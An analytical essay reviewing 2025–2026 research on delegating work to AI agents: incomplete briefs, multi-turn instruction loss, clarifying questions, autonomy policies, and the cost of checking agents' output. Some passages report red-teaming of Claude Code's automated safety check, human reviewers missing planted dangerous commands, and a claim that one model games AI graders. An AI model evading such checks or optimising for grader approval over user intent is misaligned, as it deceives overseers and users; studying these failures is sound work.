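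If a ten-hour course had no effect, that wouldn't prove that experience is useless, because so little teaching can't reproduce five years of managing. Researchers could test experience more directly by measuring how well candidates for a first supervisor's job delegate to agents, both before the promotion decision and a year after it. They would then compare the candidates who got the job with those who narrowly missed it. If the new supervisors improved more, and both groups had used agents equally often, managing people probably taught them something that carries over.

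## Can people state what they want and supply the context?

A course in delegation can teach people to write fuller briefs, but only about things they already know and can put into words. Suppose a charity manager asks an agent for an annual report. The manager may forget to mention the 12-page limit, which a course could help prevent. They may also know exactly how the charity's reports should sound but be unable to describe it beyond "warm but not gushing". And they may not realize until they see a draft that they would rather open with one family's story than with the accounts.

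A better brief can fully fix only the forgotten page limit, which a checklist or a single question would bring out. The manager's sense of the right tone is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. A brief can convey some tacit knowledge by example, so three old reports will probably help the agent more than another paragraph describing the tone. But the manager can't specify in advance how the report should open, because they don't have a preference yet.

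People can also lack facts about their own task. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most timed-out payments have gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, but an agent could find out by reading the records.

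In 100 real sessions with coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of opening instructions left out something the project turned out to need. They judged that an agent could have used the project itself to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

### What an agent's brief must add

A description of the finished work is not enough when an agent can also send messages, spend money or change records. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose a written policy that sets out what the agent may do alone, what it may only propose and what it may never do. The policy also covers when to stop, what to remember and when to return control. One of their examples is an agent that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital:

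| Part of the policy | Hospital discharge agent |
|---|---|
| Finished when | Every medication discrepancy is resolved or passed to staff, and a clinician has signed off the discharge |
| Stops when | Chart data are still missing after two hours, the system is unavailable, or a clinician overrides it |
| May do alone | Read the chart, compare medication lists, look up scheduling information |
| May only propose | Discharge instructions, which a clinician must approve |
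| May never do | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |
| May remember | The full record until the case closes, then only anonymized patterns |
| Returns control | After a set number of failed attempts to resolve a conflict, or when time runs out |

Stopping conditions are easy to forget because human workers rarely need them. An employee who can't get through to an insurer will eventually tell someone, but an agent may keep trying all night. Arora and colleagues say that omitting these conditions is a common source of runaway behaviour.

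Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add limits on resources and a schedule for progress reports. They would also restrict the agent's access, for example by letting it read certain rows of a database but not change them. Controls should be tighter where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, so sending an email needs tighter controls than drafting one. Tomašev and colleagues accept that below a certain "complexity floor" these measures take more effort than the task is worth, so they probably wouldn't suit a restaurant booking.

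Both papers are proposals, and Arora and colleagues developed theirs with advice from two practitioners. Neither paper tests whether ordinary users can write such a policy or whether it prevents accidents. But an employer could write most of the policy once for each kind of work, so staff would only have to add the details of the task. The most important limits shouldn't depend on wording. A payment card with a $500 limit still caps spending if the agent loses track of an instruction, which can easily happen in a long conversation.

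### When instructions arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks in two ways, either with the whole instruction in one message or with a simulated user revealing it bit by bit. One task was to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the piecemeal version, the user first asked how long Jay would take to get ready for the snowball fight, and gave the numbers in later messages.

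Laban and colleagues found that language models' scores fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when the instructions came in pieces. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording needed to split the instructions explained little of the loss. The models tended to guess missing details, answer too soon, and then rely on their early answers even after the user had supplied those details. Their scores also became erratic, with an average gap of about 50 points out of 100 between a model's good and bad runs on the same piecemeal instruction.

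Newer models seem to lose less, though still a good deal. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and found that GPT-4o lost 19 points and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a larger average loss, 36 points across eight models. The two averages are not comparable, because the later figure covers only four of the original six kinds of task and leaves out summaries, on which models lose least.

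How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the type of work. In the test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% on code but from 94% to 43% on database queries. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), a simulated user revealed details, revised them and switched tasks, making six such changes per conversation. GPT-5.5's score fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics but only from 86% to 80% on software problems. Programmers may therefore succeed with vague opening requests more often than other users do, which could be another reason software leads in the use of agents.

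Starting with a vague request hurts results more on larger software jobs. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 coding tasks with many layers of requirements. A simulated user, acting like a demanding senior developer, started with a vague request, inspected the work and added requirements one at a time. GPT-5.5 solved 48% of the tasks with full instructions and 25% with this user, while its cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 51% to 27%. Of the causes of failure identified, about a third were forgotten requirements and another third were technical bugs. In about 12% of cases the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement, so the test makes the agents look somewhat worse than they are.

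Thinking aloud can also make a model less accurate. When Chen and colleagues had users propose a change and then reject it, accuracy fell by a further eight points. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested raising Jairus's rate to $0.90, then dropped the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and gave the difference in their earnings as $8 instead of $6. Similarly, an agent booking a client dinner could use a budget that someone had suggested and then withdrawn.

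### Do agents ask the right questions?

An agent that notices a gap can ask about it. To test this, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues added three to five gaps or contradictions to each of 300 software and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026). For example, one request to count "quick" pit stops in motor races didn't define "quick". The researchers chose details that an agent couldn't find by searching or guess by luck, and provided a simulated colleague who would answer relevant questions.

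When given all the information, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing details, they solved 5% to 39%. On software tasks, having to ask reduced their success rates from 67%–85% to below 10%.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks, finding 61% of the gaps, while GPT-5.4 found only 23%. An agent has to resolve every gap to complete a task. If it finds each of four gaps with a probability of 0.61, independently of the others, it finds all four only 14% of the time (0.61⁴). With three attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 36%, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. Depending on the model, between 36% and 55% of the questions asked on database tasks were relevant, so a real colleague would have spent much of the time on questions that didn't matter.

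Agents can't ask everything at the start because many gaps become visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read the task description but not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. Somebody therefore has to be available to answer questions while the agent works.

Newer models do much better when they are clearly told to ask questions. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Agents first questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test on 67% of the projects, the highest of nine models. The model scored 87.5% on a separate quiz about what the client wanted. Models with higher quiz scores also tended to build better software, although a more capable model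 would probably do better at both.

The simulated client knew all the requirements, so it could help an agent more than the owner of the shop with the failing checkout could. Liu and colleagues tested agents with users who didn't know what their task required. They built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. On average, the user's opening instruction covered fewer than one of the five. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than they did with full instructions. The success rate of one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell by 53 points.

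These instructions probably omit far more than most real ones do, so the size of the loss doesn't predict how much agents would lose in ordinary use. Scores were 16 to 34 points higher when the researchers told agents to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, and to investigate the rest, than when they told agents to follow it literally. Users could add the same guidance to every brief, which would reduce but not remove what Imas and colleagues call specification hazard.

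Questions also take up the user's time, and Perplexity's agent already pauses for the user in 38% of sessions. In the formula for the expected saving, raising the success rate by *d* saves *d × H*, where *H* is the time the task takes by hand. A question that takes two minutes to answer therefore saves time on a one-hour task if it raises the success rate by more than 3.3 percentage points. On a seven-hour task, half a point is enough. On a ten-minute restaurant booking, the question has to add more than 20 points, so an agent should seldom ask questions on tasks this short, even if it asks freely on longer ones such as building a financial model.

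A reader commenting on One Useful Thing suggests that people shouldn't write briefs alone. The reader points out that Claude Code has a tool that interviews the user with multiple-choice questions and can build the brief from the answers. The questions should catch most forgotten details. They may also bring out some tacit knowledge, since the charity's manager could choose the best of three sample paragraphs without being able to explain the choice.

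### What staff learn on the job

Over a year in an office, an employee picks up context that nobody set out to teach them, such as which client hates phone calls or that "urgent" from the finance director means by Friday. An agent has to get the same context from the brief or the company's files, and much of it isn't written down.

Software teams try to supply missing context through context files, which are standing instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of each job. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested two agents on three software projects and found no measurable gain in correctness, though the study was too small to rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the files reduced how often agents needlessly ran a project's full set of tests.

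Those files mostly contained style guides, notes on the software's structure and error-handling conventions. A capable agent could work out much of this from the code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) distinguishes in its experiments between files that developers wrote and files that a model generated. A model that has seen only the project can summarize what is already there, which may save time, but it can't add what a developer remembers from a meeting. A context file is most likely to help if it contains things the agent couldn't find, such as a promise to a customer.

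Letting a model search for background also helps, but doesn't fully make up for piecemeal instructions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that looking up documents improved models' answers, but with every search method they still did worse on average when the question arrived in parts.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay that AI models' inability to learn on the job was a major limit on their usefulness. Patel wrote that people are valuable at work more because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice than because of their raw intelligence. Patel compared correcting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has to play from those instructions alone. Patel argued that nobody would learn this way, however good the instructions, because so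 much of the skill is tacit.

Many assistants and agents can now save facts about a user or consult past conversations, so users should not have to mention the same nut allergy every week. Fin's human assistants kept customers' preferences on file for the same reason. Saved notes help less with the tone of an annual report, unless the agent also keeps the manager's corrected drafts and can learn from them. Tomašev and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that long-term memory was still an open research problem and that current systems did not readily support continual learning.

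Saved notes also go out of date. The models that Chen and colleagues tested often confused what a user had once said with what the user still wanted within a single conversation. Notes from two years of work could cause more confusion, though the test doesn't show that they would. Arora and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what an agent may remember, for whom and for how long, which few employers have to decide for their staff.

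In November 2026 Patel announced a change of mind about the pace of AI. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI has progressed in mathematics. But mathematics is unusually well suited to delegation, because the statement of a theorem is close to a complete brief. An agent can prove it without knowing anything about the workplace of the person who asked. When a task does depend on that context, more capable agents should get better at inferring what people want from a few old documents, but they will still need access to those documents, and some of what staff know isn't written down.

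### Drafts as a way to find out what one wants

As the reader who objected to Mollick's equation pointed out, some revision is useful if people discover part of what they want only by seeing a draft. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect highly subjective tasks, such as designing a logo, to need repeated human feedback.

In the coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined, an agent could have inferred from the project itself about half of the useful requirements that users added later, so some revision may have been avoidable. Users had to supply the other half, although they may have forgotten to mention some of it at first. The Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar* suggest that clients disclose most of what they left out fairly early. When requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69% of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

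Agents make it much easier for people to discover what they want by looking at drafts. A manager would hesitate to ask an employee for three versions of an annual report and then reject two, but an agent can draft each one in minutes. For a task that depends on taste, a short brief and a quick look at two rough drafts may take less of the user's time than a long brief. The user doesn't have to check the figures in a draft that exists only to settle the structure. This approach doesn't suit actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a client.

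But exploring leaves a conversation full of abandoned ideas and half-stated requirements, and models do badly under those conditions. In tests by Laban and colleagues on four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59 out of 100 when the instructions came in pieces, 77 when the user restated them all at the end, and 91 when the same pieces came together in a new conversation. Once users have worked out what they want, they should therefore usually start a new conversation with a single complete brief.

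They shouldn't always throw away the earlier work, though. Li, Fu and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had them answer again. This raised scores by 22 points on tasks that involved calling software tools but lowered them by 13 points on code, perhaps because the earlier replies contained programs worth building on. Someone who starts over on software should probably give the agent the latest version of the code along with the new brief.

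## Does checking become cheaper as agents produce more?

If an agent drafts three annual reports in a few minutes, the manager still has to read all three. If checking is what limits delegation, the amount of finished work should grow much more slowly than the drafts, code and ideas that agents produce. Software development is a good place to test this because each stage of the work leaves a record.

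### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI may have been using it privately. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on a task independently and return finished changes.

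The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared code.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

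Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The gap between commits and releases is a little smaller than it looks. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software. It is therefore fairer to compare the 30% with the 140% rise in commits with the other two kinds of tool. A release also counts once however many new features it contains, so developers may be delivering more than 30% extra.

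Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing or testing. Their results fit an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity is zero for inputs like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without extra wheels, and high for inputs like butter and margarine. At 0.25, code is a poor replacement for human effort. If human effort became 10% more expensive relative to code, a team would raise its ratio of code to human effort by only about 2.5%.

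Suppose code and human effort have equal weight at some stage, so that a 1% increase in either raises output by about half a per cent. If code rises 2.8-fold and human effort stays fixed, output is multiplied by

*(½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) = 1.24*

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. Output rises by 24%. With unlimited code the first term in the brackets disappears, and output still rises by only 26%.

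The equal weights are illustrative. If code had a weight of four-fifths, the same 2.8-fold increase in code would raise output by 62%, and unlimited code would raise it by 71%. Human effort can also change, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more on the later stages. With equal weights, if AI also made people 20% more effective at their part of the work, output would rise by 47% instead of 24%. That is a gain of 23 percentage points, whereas going from 2.8 times as much code to unlimited code adds two. A modest tool for reviewers could therefore raise output more than a tool that writes code much faster.

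Besides checking, human effort in the model includes deciding what to build, polishing it, and finding out whether anybody wants it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, where the number of new products has generally increased since mid-2025. Total use of new products in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. Quicker review would have put more of these apps on sale but would not have increased demand for them. The study is good evidence that agents' output runs into human limits, but review is only one of several possible limits.

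### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined code review using the records of a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

In data covering 802 developers, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. He et al. can link roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it.

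The increase doesn't appear to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Managers had the largest proportional gain from adopting AI, at about 86%. This is weak evidence that managing people prepares someone to work with agents, because there were only 42 managers and they had probably written little code before.

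Demirer and colleagues found an even larger increase in pull requests, so a doubling is compatible with their results. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure how much software reached customers or how much customers used it.

Reviewers struggled to keep up, because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People wrote review comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

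People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests but a larger number. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. On these figures, people reviewed about 211 instead of 89, and commented on about 65 instead of 39. The number that no human reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo a change already merged into the shared code, fell slightly. After merging a change written with AI, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If less human review had let in much more obviously broken code, both measures should have risen. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps much of the old review had found little that mattered, and in either case checking would have come to take less effort.

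But reverts reveal only some kinds of fault. A team reverts a change when it soon notices a problem and can remove the change cleanly. It is more likely to patch a small bug. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that works today may be tangled enough to slow later changes. The share of pull requests written with AI rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of that code had been in use for less than six months when the study ended.

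Bug fixes are another reason for doubt. By April 2026, developers' use of AI was associated with 2.6 times as many bug fixes, compared with 2.1 times as many new features. Some of these bug fixes may have been for old problems that nobody had had time to address. He and colleagues had no records of reported bugs, so they couldn't distinguish those from fixes to new AI-written code.

Human review didn't get faster, either. After the first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. The company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers, and late in the study it began letting AI approve some changes automatically. AI review takes less human effort, but nobody has yet measured its quality well.

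### How well people check

An approval without a comment may follow careful reading or none at all. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of fatigue in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who regularly reviewed agents' pull requests on public projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. The median wait between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

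Over the same months, approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more generous. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers with a growing workload stop looking closely at changes after approving many harmless ones.

But better code would produce much the same pattern. A reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, and the agents received updates during the study. Yu and colleagues argue that experience mattered more than the passing of time, but for any one reviewer the two increase together. They also had no direct measure of the code's quality. The longer waits suggest that agents' work was piling up, which could plausibly have tired reviewers, but these data can't show that reviewers missed more errors.

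Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that planted dangerous commands to see whether 1,053 paid professional testers would notice them. The testers used Claude Code, which asked permission for its actions. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

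Better code can't explain this decline, because the command was always dangerous. The testers may have cared less than ordinary users would, since their own projects weren't at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check. Even allowing for both, a safeguard that fails about six times in seven is weak.

Anthropic's figures from real use are less clear-cut. Users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, which could be the right rate because most commands are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

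Part of the difference must be that people reject plans for more reasons. Someone may turn down a sound plan because reading it made them realize they want something else. A plan also comes once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants done, whereas a command may be the fortieth that afternoon, and judging it requires knowing what some obscure option does to the files. People seem to check better when the question is about their own goals, and spending several minutes on a plan takes about as much effort as dozens of hurried approvals.

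Many users have already stopped checking individual actions. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. As in Huang and colleagues' model, people check less when checks rarely find anything. The permission requests probably protected these users less than one would expect from how many there were.

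### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Outside software, the best evidence comes from scientists. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 of them, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. The survey covers AI of all kinds, including chatbots and specialized scientific models, so it is better evidence about checking AI output in general than about checking agents' work.

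Saving time early in a project seems to have moved the delay to a later stage. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. In addition, 44%, including some of the same people, said their main bottleneck had moved to later work such as experiments and data collection.

Checking takes up a noticeable part of the time saved, but usually not most of it. Among surveyed scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The survey used online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, who may check faster than their colleagues or be less inclined to check.

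The averages combine very different kinds of checking. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says that a mathematician or computer scientist reviews a proof or some code, whereas a biologist may have to go into the laboratory. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. A model can take seconds to predict what a protein does, but someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system to find out whether the prediction is right.

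Laboratory robots can take over some of this, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that the experiments they can run are still mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Codreanu doesn't expect the cost of checking to vanish as models improve, because clinical trials, repeated experiments and expert judgement are central to science.

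A growing backlog can be useful. A laboratory with time for ten experiments a year is better off choosing them from 50 hypotheses than from 20, provided that somebody can tell which are the most promising. The survey didn't measure the hypotheses' quality, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. If most are poor, scientists will spend much of their saved time sorting them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for policymakers and research funders. Peer review will also need help to cope, according to the paper, and AI is the obvious source of that help.

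### Can AI check AI?

Software can do the checking when people can define exactly what counts as correct. Formal proofs are the clearest case. Lean, a program for checking proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the intended theorem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

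Tests of ordinary code are less complete. A test for an online shop might confirm that a $50 order with a 10% discount costs $45. The tests won't cover a customer who enters two discount codes unless somebody thought of that case. If an agent misunderstood the brief and also wrote the tests, the code can pass them all and still be wrong. People therefore have to check the tests, which is usually quicker than checking the code but requires them to know what the software is for.

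An automated check can also succeed by having a narrower task. The one in Claude Code looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and doesn't judge whether the agent's work is good. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the check with examples designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of these examples it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

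Anthropic also reports fewer serious accidents with the automated check. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands, because users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. Another weakness is that a model graded the harm.

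Judging the overall quality of a piece of work is harder. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT‑5.5's freelance projects as human judges did. Agents may also learn to get high ratings from such judges. Mowshowitz warns in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression of one model, but if it is right, a firm that relied on AI graders could see its pass rate rise while its customers became less satisfied.

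*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement where no answer key exists. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for research on AI safety. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals on each question individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points out of five.

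AI models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, and almost all the models scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were leading models on general tests of agents.

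Part of the trouble is the question itself, on which the researchers agreed only an estimated 53% of the time before they talked to one another. Agreement reached 77% only after they had discussed it and Baig and colleagues had removed the close calls. Nobody carried out both proposals, so it is also unknown whether the preferred one would lead to better research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

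Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But even a model that did as well as the researchers would disagree with them on nearly a quarter of these relatively easy cases. Neither a person nor a machine can yet check this kind of work both quickly and reliably.

### How the cost depends on the task

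Checking is easiest when the time it takes doesn't grow with the size of the job. A mathematician has to read the statement of the theorem whether the proof is two pages long or two thousand. In the formula for the expected saving, *pH − b − v*, the time spent checking (*v*) stays the same while the time the task would take by hand (*H*) grows, so delegation saves more time as agents take on longer work. Checking time is similarly stable when the only goal is to make a program run faster. Restaurant bookings are also quick to check, but they take too little time by hand for delegation to save much.

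Checking routine code and agents' individual actions is taking people less effort because automated checks are taking over. Some of the work saved may only be postponed. The company that He and colleagues studied will find out over the next few years what its AI reviewers missed. Changes to old code may also remain hard to check. In the company's projects from before 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, too little to distinguish from no effect, compared with 44% in newer projects. The older projects used older technology, which could explain part of the difference, but reviewers also most need to remember why the code was written a certain way when they work on these projects.

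Much office work still falls in between. Experts in GDPval took about a quarter as long to review a piece of work as to produce it. Better agents make fewer mistakes, but users still have to check for them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that the organization expects of an employee. Users can use the brief to ask for work that should be quicker to check, such as a spreadsheet that links each figure to its source.

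When tasks repeat, people can also check a sample. Someone who delegates 300 invoices might check 30 of them. If all 30 are right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. That may be acceptable if each mistake takes a few minutes to correct, but not if one could send $100,000 to the wrong account.

Checking can cost as much as doing the work when the likeliest fault is something missing. If an agent writes a legal memo, a lawyer can quickly confirm that the cases it cites exist and support the argument. To make sure that it hasn't overlooked an important case, the lawyer may have to repeat the search. Then *v* equals *H*, and the expected saving becomes

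*pH − b − H = −b − (1 − p)H*

which is negative even if the agent never fails. Delegating might still produce a better memo, since two searches find more than one, but it can't save time unless the lawyer accepts some risk of an omission. The same is true of a survey of competitors or a list of possible side effects.

Testing a hypothesis in the laboratory takes far longer than thinking of one. Delegation doesn't add this time, because scientists have to test their own ideas too. An agent that suggests a good hypothesis saves them the hours they would have spent looking for one, but the experiment still takes months.
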